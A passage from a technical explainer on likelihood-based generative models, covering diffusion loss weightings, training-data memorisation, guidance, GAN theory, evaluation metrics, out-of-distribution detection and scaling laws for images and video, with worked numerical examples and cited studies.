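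Monotonic losses are therefore equivalent to the ELBO on data with Gaussian noise added. The network receives the noise level as an input during training, and the user sets it to zero to generate clean images. Two widely used losses are monotonic. Flow matching with straight paths trains a network to predict the direction from noise to image, and v-prediction trains it to predict a mixture of image and noise. Noise prediction with the popular cosine schedule is not monotonic, and neither is the original simple loss, whose weight relative to the bound rises until about step 300 and then falls by half. In Kingma and Gao's ImageNet experiments, monotonic weightings generally gave images as good as or better than the weightings they replaced.

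### How close this is to maximum likelihood

Training a diffusion model with uniform weights is approximately maximum-likelihood training, because it raises a lower bound on the log-likelihood of clean images. Training with a monotonic weighting raises the same kind of bound for a mixture of clean and noisy images, typically with a very small share of clean ones. Training with a non-monotonic weighting, like the one from 2020, maximises neither bound. It still uses the same regression problems as the bound, and would learn the data distribution given unlimited data and a perfect network.

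Many generators, including Stable Diffusion, apply diffusion to the output of a pretrained encoder instead of to pixels. Kingma and Gao's analysis still holds, but the bound then applies to the encoder's output, as it does to codes in most speech generators.

### The exact minimiser copies the training set

In practice, the average in the loss runs over a finite training set, and this changes the ideal solution completely. Let x₁, …, xₙ now stand for the n training images. The best prediction of the original image is a weighted average of them:

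```
best prediction  =  Σᵢ cᵢ xᵢ          cᵢ  proportional to  exp( −‖ xₜ − aₜxᵢ ‖² / 2sₜ² )
```

The weights cᵢ add up to 1 and are largest for the images closest to the noisy input. Suppose the squared distances to two of the scaled images are 1 and 2. When sₜ is 1, the nearer image gets about 1.6 times the weight of the other. When sₜ is 0.1, it gets e⁵⁰ times the weight. As the noise shrinks, nearly all the weight goes to one training image, and the sampling program ends up with a copy of it.

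Diffusion models, like text models, reproduce their training data when they reach the minimum of their training loss, but the diffusion minimiser has an explicit formula. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) cites several proofs that, in simple cases or with small datasets, optimal diffusion models can produce nothing but training data. According to *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025), this can be avoided only if the training set grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that there is an inherent gap in denoising loss between the true solution and the training-set solution, so the true solution does not minimise the training loss. Since real diffusion models mostly generate new images, their training must stop short of the minimum.

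### When copying begins

Bonnaire and colleagues trained networks of about 4 million parameters on 128 to 32,768 greyscale faces of 32 by 32 pixels. They counted a generated face as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. Good samples appeared after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies appeared after about 300 steps per training image. With 1,024 faces, the model therefore generates good new faces between about 100,000 and roughly 300,000 steps. This period extends to nearly 10 million steps with 32,768 faces, and doesn't exist with fewer than about 330.

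Most of these runs used batches of 512 images, so 300 steps per image amounts to roughly 150,000 passes over the training set. But the number of repetitions does not explain why copying starts later with larger sets. The delay still grew in proportion to the size of the set when every step used the whole training set, so that images in small and large sets had appeared equally often at any given step.

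Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to the copying solution being very irregular at low noise, where its prediction jumps from one training image to another. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first, and the smooth part of the copying solution is close to the true denoiser. The network therefore stays near the true denoiser for a long time before it learns the irregular part. They support this explanation with an analysis of a simplified network.

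*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports similar results for larger networks, with about 500 million parameters, trained for 262,144 steps on subsets of CIFAR-10. By the end of training, copies made up 1% of the output of the model trained on 16,384 images and 100% for small training sets. The number of training steps before copying began was again roughly proportional to the number of training images.

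The same work trained two models on sets of 2,048 faces with no image in common. The models generated similar images until they began copying their training images, after which each model's output moved towards its own training set. This is strong evidence that what the models learn before copying begins reflects features shared by the two sets rather than the particular faces. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) draws the same distinction, describing a memorising model as highly sensitive to the particular examples in its training set and a generalising model as much less so.

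### Competing explanations

*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) groups theories of why diffusion models generalise into three families. The first concerns capacity. With enough training images, a network has too few parameters to represent the copying solution, and Bonnaire and colleagues agree that it then never copies, however long it trains. The second concerns optimisation, and includes the delay and an effect of the learning rate. Gradient descent with large steps cannot settle in a sharply curved minimum, and the copying solution is usually one. The third concerns architecture. Convolutional networks apply the same operation to each small neighbourhood of an image, which may lead them to recombine local patterns into new images.

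According to Marion and Wu, large models do not copy their training data because training ends long before copying would begin. They consider the question largely settled. In their tests on CIFAR-10, with models of 3 to 201 million parameters, a larger training set delayed copying and improved the best images produced before copying began. Larger networks copied sooner, but their best images before that point were also better.

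Bonnaire and colleagues acknowledge that these results might not carry over to larger models and datasets. They also cite studies in which the image generators Stable Diffusion and DALL·E reproduced a non-negligible portion of their training images. A late onset of memorisation across the dataset therefore does not protect every image in it. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* proposes removing part of the network after training, which reduced memorisation and maintained image quality.

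What the network learns before it copies is less clear. Marion and Wu expected the distance between generated and real images to fall until copying began, but in their representative run it fell, rose and fell again while the training loss stayed low. They tested whether the network learns to remove heavy noise before light noise, but found no meaningful pattern when they broke the loss down by noise level. The effect did not appear in similar experiments on ImageNet, so it may be specific to small datasets.

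Their measurements also show why a held-out loss is useful. Even after the model had begun to copy training images, its generated images were almost the same distance from the training set as from the test set, because the two sets have nearly the same distribution. But the denoising loss on test images began to diverge from the training loss. That rise is an early warning of copying but doesn't prove it. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) notes that a model can overfit its training objective while still generating new images, and Bonnaire and colleagues observed a consistent lag between overfitting and copying.

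### Masked diffusion for text

The same kind of bound can train language models that do not generate text from left to right. Ho and colleagues show that if the forward process hides parts of the data one at a time in a fixed order, instead of adding Gaussian noise, the bound trains an ordinary autoregressive model. A masked diffusion model hides tokens in random order and learns to fill them in. The order is the latent variable. Suppose a two-word text has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 if the model fills in the left word first, and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if it fills in the right word first. If both orders are equally likely, the log-likelihood is ln 0.045, or −3.101 nats. The ELBO is the average of ln 0.05 and ln 0.04, or −3.107 nats. In training, the program hides a random fraction of the tokens, adds up the cross-entropy on the hidden tokens and divides by that fraction. On average, the result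 equals the negative ELBO.

Such a model can fill in several tokens at once, which is faster but brings back the problem of averages. If half of the training texts say "New York" and half say "Los Angeles", a model that fills in both words at once draws them independently, so half of its outputs are "New Angeles" or "Los York". In *Explorative Modeling*, Gladstone, Ji and Du (2026) show a more extreme case, in which a model trained with the standard masked objective produced the word "the" over and over. Their training method gave progressively better text, and they report gains for language, images and video.

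### Training on the best of several guesses

Explorative modelling is another way to avoid the averaging problem. For each training example, the network produces K candidate outputs, and only the candidate closest to the example contributes to the loss. This loss resembles the negative log-likelihood of an equally weighted mixture of K narrow Gaussians, in which the Gaussian nearest the example dominates.

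For the pixel that is +1 or −1, a generator could output +g or −g at random. The best g is 0 with one candidate, as in ordinary regression, 0.5 with two independent candidates, and 0.94 with five. The output therefore moves towards the real values as the number of candidates, K, grows.

Gladstone and colleagues report that, on control tasks, models trained this way matched diffusion models while using 16 to 256 times fewer generation steps. When they added the method to existing image, video and language models, the improvement grew from 7% to 36% as training data increased.

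In its simplest form, however, the loss does not preserve the data's proportions as likelihood does. Suppose 90% of the pixels are +1 and the generator can output only +1 or −1. With ten independent candidates, the loss is lowest when the generator outputs +1 just 56% of the time, whereas maximum likelihood would give 90%. The 56% is lower because a rare value needs to appear only once among the ten candidates to be matched.

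## Images: likelihood and sample quality

Ho and colleagues compared two diffusion models on CIFAR-10, and the one with the better likelihood bound produced much worse images. Its bound was better by only 0.05 bits per colour value, but each image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), so the difference adds up to about 106 nats per image. In *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) had already shown how a model can have a better likelihood but worse samples. They argue that average log-likelihood and the visual quality of samples are largely independent in high dimensions.

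### High likelihood with bad samples

Let g be an excellent model of photographs and n a model that produces only noise. A mixture of the two draws 1% of its samples from g and 99% from n. Its log-likelihood on a photograph x is

```
log [ 0.01·g(x) + 0.99·n(x) ]   ≥   log [ 0.01·g(x) ]   =   log g(x) − log 100
```

The mixture's loss is therefore at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, above that of g for an image of any size, even though 99 of every 100 samples are noise. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, this is about 0.002 bits per value. Theis and colleagues note that models of CIFAR-10 can differ by thousands of nats per image, so comparing likelihoods would hardly show the difference between the mixture and g.

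If a share b of a model's samples are images that never occur in the data, real images get at most 1 − b of the model's probability, so its forward KL is at least −ln(1 − b). To guarantee that b stays below 1%, the forward KL must be no more than about 0.01 nats per image, or 0.000005 bits per colour value. Nobody can check whether a model meets this standard, because the entropy of photographs is unknown.

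The mixture is still a good predictor when it starts from a real image. Suppose g needs 3.5 bits per colour value, while n gives all 256 levels equal probability and needs 8. A photograph is then about 2 to the power 13,800 times more probable under g than under n, which far outweighs the 99-to-1 odds in favour of noise. If a program uses the mixture to classify a photograph or fill in missing pixels, g gets practically all the weight. Theis and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't need to produce realistic samples to do well in such applications.

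### Good samples with poor likelihood

A model that replays stored training images has perfect samples but an infinite loss on new images. Theis and colleagues also consider a version that adds invisible Gaussian noise to each stored image. If the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level out of 256, and a new photograph differs from its closest stored image by 30 levels per colour value, the loss is about 650 bits per value, compared with 8 for a model of uniform noise.

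Looking at samples may not reveal that a model has copied its training images. To show that it hasn't, researchers often print generated images beside their nearest training images, measured by pixel differences. But a model that stores slightly shifted copies could easily pass this test. Theis and colleagues shifted crops of CIFAR-10 images by a few pixels and searched for the nearest training image. In one example, a shift of two pixels was enough to return a different image.

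Replacing the noise in the 99-to-1 mixture with the replaying model makes 99% of the samples look real, and the log-likelihood is again at most 4.61 nats lower than that of g. Any likelihood model can thus be made to produce realistic samples with almost no loss in likelihood.

These mixtures are artificial, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce one. Theis and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which models with higher likelihood fooled human observers more often, but the study used small image patches, and all its models minimised forward KL. Likelihood and appearance may well improve together within one family of models, but this relationship can fail to hold when the training objective changes.

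Researchers also can't reliably estimate a model's likelihood from its samples alone. The Parzen window estimate, a method common at the time, placed a small Gaussian on each generated image and computed the likelihood of test images under the resulting distribution. On handwritten digits, this method gave a simple clustering model 313 nats, higher than the 243 it gave samples from the true distribution.

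### Adversarial networks

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) were the main alternative for images before diffusion models. A generator network turns random noise into an image, usually in a single pass, and a discriminator network estimates the probability d(x) that an image x is real. The discriminator's parameters change to increase the following quantity, and the generator's to decrease it:

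```
average of log d(x) over real images   +   average of log(1 − d(x)) over generated images
```

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) review the theory of GANs in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*. If the data have distribution p and a fixed generator has distribution q, the best discriminator is d(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). With this discriminator, the GAN objective equals twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p and q, minus a constant. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of KL(p‖m) and KL(q‖m), where m is an equal mixture of p and q. It is zero only when p and q match, so a perfect GAN would also learn the data distribution.

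The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds ln 2, so it penalizes a model only a limited amount for failing to cover some of the data. For the clerk's coin records, a model that writes only "heads" has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.216 nats, whereas its forward KL is infinite. The generator also learns only from the images it produces. If it never produces a certain kind of image, the discriminator's output on real images of that kind gives the generator no gradient.

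Theis and colleagues fitted a single round Gaussian to data from several Gaussians. Minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence gave a Gaussian that matched one cluster well and ignored other data, while maximum likelihood gave a broad one that also covered empty space. They caution that practical GANs can optimise a very different objective from this divergence. The divergence therefore only partly explains mode collapse, the well-documented tendency of GANs to drop parts of the data.

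### Measuring quality and coverage separately

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) does not separate lost variety from poor quality. It summarises the classifier features of real and generated images by their means and covariances. For a single feature with mean m and standard deviation s, the distance is

```
FID  =  (m_real − m_generated)²  +  (s_real − s_generated)²
```

Samples that vary 10% too little therefore get the same penalty as samples that vary 10% too much. Precision and recall measure the two errors separately. In a common version, one draws a ball around each real image in feature space, just large enough to reach its third-nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that lie in at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real images that lie in at least one ball drawn the same way around the generated images.

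Esmaeilzadeh, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues (*One Pass Is Not Enough*, 2026) computed all three measures for published CIFAR-10 models and for their own generator.

| Model | Training | FID (lower is better) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL | Adversarial | 1.86 | 0.674 | 0.467 |
| EDM | Diffusion | 1.96 | 0.675 | 0.618 |
| Their generator | Implicit maximum likelihood | 3.97 | 0.896 | 0.773 |

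StyleGAN-XL and EDM have similar FIDs and almost the same precision, but EDM covers far more of the real images. One would expect this difference between adversarial and likelihood-based training, although the models also differ in architecture and sampling.

The third method, implicit maximum likelihood estimation, finds the closest match to each training image in a pool of generated images, then trains the generator to make that match closer. Its generator has the best precision and recall in the comparison but a worse FID. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues measured precision and recall against the training set, so the generator may score higher partly because its images are close to particular training images.

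*How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model can achieve perfect fidelity and diversity by resampling its training data. The paper adds a measure called authenticity, the share of generated samples that are not copies. Precision and recall also ignore proportions. If a collection of cat photographs includes a few caracals, a wild species, a model that generates mostly caracals can score perfectly if it covers the same range of images. Alaa and colleagues correct this by repeating the measurement on smaller regions. For example, if the smallest region that holds half of the real images holds 90% of the generated ones, the model generates too many images from that region.

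### Classifier-free guidance

Many image generators do not sample from the distribution they learned. Classifier-free guidance changes each denoising step to strengthen the influence of a condition c, such as a class label or a caption. During training, the program randomly removes the condition from some examples, so a single network learns to predict noise both with and without it. During generation, it combines the two predictions:

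```
guided prediction  =  ε̂(xₜ, c)  +  w · [ ε̂(xₜ, c) − ε̂(xₜ) ]
```

Here w is the guidance scale, and w = 0 leaves the model unchanged. A larger w exaggerates whatever the condition changes in the prediction. Zheng and colleagues describe the resulting distribution as

```
guided distribution   ∝   q(x|c) · [ q(x|c) / q(x) ]^w   ∝   q(x|c) · q(c|x)^w
```

The second form follows from Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each image by a power of the probability that someone who saw the image would assign it to c. (The formula holds at each noise level separately, so the finished images follow it only approximately.)

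Suppose a model has learned the correct distribution of photographs labelled "cat", in which 60% show the cat clearly, 30% show it partly hidden and 10% show a distant shape that could equally be a dog. Suppose also that the probability of the label "cat" given the image is 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5 for these three kinds, respectively.

| | No guidance | w = 1 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear views | 0.600 | 0.672 | 0.778 |
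| Partly hidden cats | 0.300 | 0.271 | 0.205 |
| Distant shapes | 0.100 | 0.057 | 0.017 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.898 | 0.784 | 0.589 |
| Loss on real cat photographs (nats) | 0.898 | 0.917 | 1.035 |

Guidance makes generated images easier to recognise but less varied, and raises the loss on real photographs. Truncated sampling has the same effects in text.

Even so, guidance often lowers the FID considerably. In the results that Zheng and colleagues collected, it cut the FID of DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer, from 9.62 to 2.27 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. This is probably because an imperfect model spreads its probability too widely, so narrowing the distribution somewhat brings the features of generated images closer to those of real ones.

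A variant called autoguidance supports this explanation. It replaces the unconditional prediction with a conditional one from a worse model, which is smaller or less trained. The guided sampler then moves away from the worse model's errors instead of towards the most recognisable members of a class. For EDM2-S, a small diffusion model, on 64-by-64 ImageNet images, ordinary guidance lowered the FID from 1.58 to 1.48 and autoguidance lowered it to 1.01. Both methods need a second prediction at every step.

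### A test of the mode-covering explanation

Zheng and colleagues asked whether further training could bring similar gains without guidance. They argue that mode covering limits the image quality of likelihood models. Their method, Direct Discriminative Optimization (DDO), fine-tunes a pretrained likelihood model with a GAN's discriminator loss, without adding a separate discriminator network.

A frozen copy of the model, q_ref, supplies the fake images. The trainable copy, q, defines the discriminator through a ratio of likelihoods:

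```
d(x)   =   q(x) / ( q(x) + q_ref(x) )

loss   =   − average of log d(x) over real images
           − average of log(1 − d(x)) over images from q_ref
```

The best possible discriminator is p(x)/(p(x) + q_ref(x)), where p is the data distribution. The trainable model q can produce it only if q equals p, so with unlimited capacity DDO has the same solution as maximum likelihood. For diffusion models, Zheng and colleagues replace the exact likelihoods with ELBO-based estimates.

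After fine-tuning, the FID without guidance fell from 1.79 to 1.30 on CIFAR-10, from 1.58 to 0.97 on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels and from 1.96 to 1.26 at 512 × 512. The starting models for CIFAR-10 and the smaller ImageNet images scored 1.85 and 1.60 when retested for the paper. Fine-tuning ran for 16 to 28 rounds, and the best new model from each round replaced the frozen copy. Each round took less than 1% of the original training. The method also lowered the FID of VAR-d30, an autoregressive image model, from 4.74 to 1.79 without guidance in two rounds of at most 80 steps each.

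Continued training with the original diffusion loss did not improve the FID on CIFAR-10, so extra training alone does not explain the gains. Zheng and colleagues see this as evidence of an inherent limit of forward KL. But the gradient of their basic loss is the likelihood gradient with an extra weight of 1 − d(x) on each image. At the start of a round, the two copies are identical, so this weight is one half for every image. With exact likelihoods, the first step therefore points, on average, in the same direction as a maximum-likelihood step. Any advantage must come from later steps, from the ELBO estimates or from two coefficients that Zheng and colleagues add in practice.

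One of these coefficients, β, multiplies the logarithm of the likelihood ratio and is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. For a suitable value of the other, the ideal solution becomes

```
q(x)   ∝   p(x) · [ p(x) / q_ref(x) ]^(1/β − 1)
```

This overshoots the data distribution. Suppose the data contain two kinds of image in equal numbers, and the frozen copy generates the first kind 55% of the time and the second 45%. At β = 0.1, the ideal solution would generate the second kind 86% of the time. Training in short rounds stops well before that point. The formula closely resembles the one for guidance, a comparison Zheng and colleagues also make.

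The FID results show that the means and covariances of the generated features moved closer to those of real images. Zheng and colleagues do not report precision, recall or held-out likelihood, so it is unclear whether the models now produce fewer bad images, cover more of the data or both. FID also cannot rule out copying, since a model that reproduced all the reference images would score zero. Zheng and colleagues also used FID to choose the coefficients and the best model in each round, with hundreds of candidates per round on CIFAR-10. This selection probably improved the reported scores somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain reductions of 30 to 40%. DDO therefore shows that these models could be improved without making them larger, but not that mode covering had limited their performance.

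### Likelihood and unfamiliar images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that for several pairs of datasets, a likelihood model trained on one gave higher probability to images from the other than to images from its own. Low probability therefore did not identify the images unlike the training data. They used Glow, an invertible model with an exact likelihood, and measured the loss in bits per colour value, or per pixel for grey images.

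| Training data | Loss on its own test images | Loss on foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

The gap for house numbers is about 3,300 bits per image. An autoregressive model and a VAE showed the same effect. It appeared throughout Glow's training, so stopping early would not have prevented it, and averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference. But a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers.

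Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to differences in variance. House-number images have roughly the same average colour values as CIFAR-10 images, but 11 to 21% lower variance, depending on the colour channel. They therefore lie closer to the centre of the distribution, where the density is higher. Making images greyer, which reduces their variance, also raised their likelihood.

Even a perfect model can have a lower loss on foreign data than on its own. In the white-noise example, a perfect model of noise with a variance of 1 has an average loss of 1.419 nats per value on its own data, but only 1.319 on foreign noise with a variance of 0.8. Over 3,072 values, the difference adds up to about 307 nats. In the Glow experiments, images of a single uniform colour had the lowest loss, at 0.589 bits, much as silence is the most probable waveform under a good audio model.

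The mathematical analysis is approximate and covers only a restricted kind of invertible model. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest more generally that the models capture low-level statistics rather than image content. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) likewise reports that the effect is strongest when the training images are more complex than the foreign ones.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that density is the wrong quantity for detecting foreign images. Whether an image is foreign depends on the ratio of its probability under the foreign distribution to its probability under the familiar one, and a model of familiar data gives only the familiar probability. In their example, familiar numbers come from a Gaussian centred on 0 and foreign numbers from one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect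 model of the familiar numbers gives a random foreign number a lower density than a random familiar one 85.5% of the time. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, does so 92.1% of the time, because its density falls steadily as the numbers increase.

Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in experiments. They trained invertible models of different sizes on celebrity photographs, and the models with better likelihoods were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. A modern diffusion transformer also failed when they used its diffusion loss as the detector.

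*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several remedies, including ratios of two likelihoods, corrections for the complexity of an image and tests of whether its likelihood is typical. According to the paper, all of these reduce the model's response to one or a few numbers, so it uses likelihoods from many parts of the model instead. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) approaches the problem through entropy. In *OOD Detection with immature Models*, partly trained invertible models, which fit the training data less well, matched and mostly outperformed fully trained ones when the detector used a separate score for each layer.

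## Video: scaling laws and exact-likelihood models

As likelihood models grow, their loss falls in much the same way on images and video as on text. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers on images, video, image–text pairs and mathematics problems. Like a language model, each transformer predicted one token at a time and minimised cross-entropy.

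### One formula for images and video

The image models treated a picture as a sequence of colour values from 0 to 255, three per pixel. For video and larger images, a separately trained encoder first replaced each 64-by-64-pixel image or frame with a grid of codes. At 256 codes per frame, a 16-frame clip became 4,096 codes.

Henighan and colleagues fitted the same formula to the losses on each kind of data:

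```
loss  =  L∞  +  (x₀ / x)^α
```

Here x is the number of parameters or the amount of computation, and L∞, x₀ and α are constants fitted separately for each dataset. As x grows, the power-law term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches L∞. Cross-entropy is the entropy of the data plus the forward KL. Henighan and colleagues therefore interpret L∞, the irreducible loss, as an estimate of the entropy, and the power-law term, the reducible loss, as an estimate of the forward KL.

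The table gives their fits for model size. The last column applies the formula to a model with a billion parameters.

| Data | Tokens per item | L∞ (nats per token) | α | Reducible loss at a billion parameters (nats per item) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 192 | 3.12 | 0.24 | 4 |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 768 | 2.64 | 0.22 | 28 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 3,072 | 2.20 | 0.13 | 356 |
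| Images, 64 × 64 pixels, as codes | 256 | 3.99 | 0.13 | 65 |
| Video, 16 frames of 64 × 64 pixels, as codes | 4,096 | 1.01 | 0.24 | 354 |

The constant for video is about a quarter of that for single images in the same code, probably because earlier frames show most of what the next one will contain. The comparison is rough because the images and clips came from different collections. The exponent α determines how much larger a model must be to reduce the loss further. Halving the reducible loss takes about 18 times as many parameters when α is 0.24, and about 200 times as many when it is 0.13.

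On 8-by-8 images, the reducible loss is only about 4 nats, compared with an estimated entropy of 600 nats. Henighan and colleagues call such models nearly perfect. That fairly describes how well they compress the images, but their samples could still be poor, because a forward KL of 4 nats allows up to 98% of samples to be impossible images.

Getting close to the minimum loss takes far more computation for larger images. A reducible loss of 1 nat per image would take an extrapolated 1,900 petaflop-days at 8 by 8 pixels, 1.7 × 10¹⁰ at 16 by 16 and 2.7 × 10²⁶ at 32 by 32. (One petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day.) For the last frame of a video clip, Henighan and colleagues forecast that getting within a few nats of the irreducible loss would take about 10¹³ parameters and 10,000 petaflop-days.

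Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned the 32-by-32 image models to classify photographs, and found that the classification error kept falling with model size even where the generative loss had almost flattened. Most of an image's nats describe fine detail, so a small change in the total can reflect a large change in how well the model represents the objects. For a sense of scale, giving the image–text models an image reduced their loss on its caption by only about 8 nats, the equivalent of two or three words.

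### Is the constant the entropy of the data?

No model reached L∞, so its value is an extrapolation. It equals the entropy only if a transformer with unlimited data, size and computation would match the data distribution exactly. If the network or the optimiser had a defect that scaling could not remove, the fitted constant would also include the resulting KL divergence.

Henighan and colleagues fitted the constant in two ways as a check. For 8-by-8 images, the trend with dataset size gave 599 nats per image and the trend with computation gave 602. For 16-by-16 images, the two trends gave 2,013 and 2,023. These are close as estimates of entropy, but the 3-nat difference at 8 by 8 is nearly as large as the KL that supposedly remains. The video estimates are less consistent, at 1.01 nats per code by model size and 0.95 by computation, a difference of roughly 250 nats per clip.

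The trends also contradict each other if extended far enough. The trend with computation eventually predicts a lower loss than the trend with dataset size allows for the amount of data the model could process with that much computation, so at least one of the trends must fail before that point. Henighan and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more efficiently from each example until the amount of data becomes the limit, but they did not test this.

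For mathematics problems, the true entropy of the answers is zero because each answer follows from its question. The fitted constants were nevertheless 0.28 nats per token in the fit by model size and 0.14 in the fit by computation, so here they do not measure the entropy of the data. Both come from test problems harder than the training problems, on which even unlimited training might leave errors.

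For language, Henighan and colleagues could not estimate a constant, so they fitted a power law without one and got an exponent of 0.070. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving out the constant changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two in six Pythia language models, and predicts a similar effect on the 0.070 exponent.

Larger models have since narrowed the range for the constant. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates the losses of public models to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte of text. Kimi-K2-Base had the lowest loss of these models under the same conditions, at 0.638. Its forward KL is about 0.045 bits per byte if the extrapolation is right, but zero if the floor is 0.638. The paper therefore repeats its analysis with both values.

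The choice of formula can matter even more. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to the losses of code models and got a substantial floor from one and a floor near zero from the other. It defends the near-zero floor by arguing that, in a finite collection of code, a long enough context occurs only once and so has only one continuation. But that argument applies to the training data, which a model can memorise. A new program may continue the same context differently, so the argument does not show that the loss on new code can approach zero.

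The meaning of a fitted loss floor also depends on what grows as the loss approaches it. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) fitted a floor to the training curve of each of eight Pythia models. Larger models had lower floors, so these floors reflect the limits of each network as well as the entropy of text. Papers still commonly interpret the floor as entropy, for instance *Scaling Learned Image Compression Models up to 1 Billion* (2025), but this interpretation requires a fit in which model size, data and training could all grow without limit.

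### Which part of the loss scales

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, propose that only one component of cross-entropy follows a power law. They record how many tokens the model ranks above the correct one. Let pₑ be the share of positions where that number is e, and Qₑ the typical probability (a geometric mean) of the correct token at those positions. With C as the sum of all Qₑ and qₑ = Qₑ/C,

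```
cross-entropy  =  − Σ pₑ log pₑ   +   Σ pₑ log (pₑ / qₑ)   −   log C
                  error-entropy       self-alignment           confidence
```

Suppose the correct token ranks first 80% of the time, when the model assigns it probability 0.7, and second 20% of the time, when the model assigns it probability 0.2. The loss is 0.607 nats, made up of 0.500 from error-entropy, 0.001 from self-alignment and 0.105 from the confidence term.

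Yan and colleagues measured these terms in 32 language models spanning five orders of magnitude in size. On Wikipedia text, a power law explained 86% of the variation in error-entropy, against 84% for the full loss, 36% for self-alignment and 2% for confidence. They argue that error-entropy makes up a smaller share of the loss in larger models, which would explain why the loss of very large models falls more slowly than a power law predicts.

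The advantage over cross-entropy is small, and in two of the three model families cross-entropy fitted better on C4, a collection of web text. The loss would also fall more slowly if it were approaching a nonzero floor. The decomposition doesn't separate entropy from model error either, because even a perfect model has error-entropy above zero. When two next words are equally likely, it ranks the wrong one first half the time.

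Other researchers try to explain the power law through the statistics of the data. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) assumes that data consist of many separate patterns whose frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies do. Larger models, or models trained on more data, learn more of the rare patterns, and the reducible loss comes from the patterns they have not yet learned.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, instead start from context length. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^(−β). In a sample of P tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about 1/√P, so a model can detect connections only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). The uncertainty about the next token, above its eventual minimum, falls with context length as n^(−γ). Substituting the distance for n gives

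```
reducible loss   ∝   P^( −γ / (2β) )
```

Both exponents come from the text, so no part of the formula is fitted to the learning curve. The formula closely matched the curves of small transformers trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia. It assumes that a model quickly learns to use the context within reach and is limited mainly by the context it can't yet reach.

Neither explanation seems to cover every kind of data. Henighan and colleagues found that loss falls with position as a power law plus a constant in text and across video frames, but not across the pixels of an image. Image models still improve with size in the usual way, so a growing context alone is unlikely to explain this improvement. Cagnetta and colleagues also cite a 2026 study that found power-law scaling on random walks over graphs, even though the data had no explicit power law.

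Henighan and colleagues found in 2020 that the best model size grew roughly as computation to the power 0.7 for every kind of data. That regularity now looks less general, because *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (2025) found that the best balance between model size and data depends on the task and the resolution. For its models, which predict raw pixels in images of up to 64 by 64, data must grow three to five times faster for image generation than for classification, and higher resolutions favour larger models over more data.

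### What video adds

A video model has to represent many possible futures. If a person at a junction is equally likely to turn left or right, a model that gives each turn a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats, while one that gives left a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of 2.31 nats. Maximum-likelihood training therefore favors keeping both futures, whereas a model trained on squared error predicts a blend of the two. A clip with 20 such choices has about a million possible futures, far more than any dataset would show from the same starting frame. With the chain rule, the model has to predict only one probability at each choice, and the entropy of all 20 choices is 13.9 nats.

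Video also has far more dimensions than the images considered so far. A five-second clip of 81 frames at 854 by 480 pixels contains about 100 million colour values, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. An excess loss of 0.0001 nats per value would add up to 10,000 nats per clip.

A model that generates video frame by frame can accumulate errors, as language models do, because blur or a colour shift in one frame becomes part of the context for the next. Many diffusion models avoid this by denoising all the frames of a clip together, but then later frames influence earlier ones, and the model cannot show the start of the clip until it has computed the end.

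*STARFlow-V* (Gu, Shen et al., November 2025) reported that the best video generators relied almost exclusively on diffusion, whose loss is closely related to a lower bound on log-likelihood. It described Wan2.1, an openly released model, as a flow-matching model, part of the same family as diffusion models. Some leading generators of 2026 may use other methods, and outsiders cannot inspect the training code of closed models such as Google's Veo 3. The label "diffusion" also does not specify the training data, any later reward-based training, or the weighting of noise levels, which determines whether the loss is a likelihood bound.

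### The change-of-variables formula

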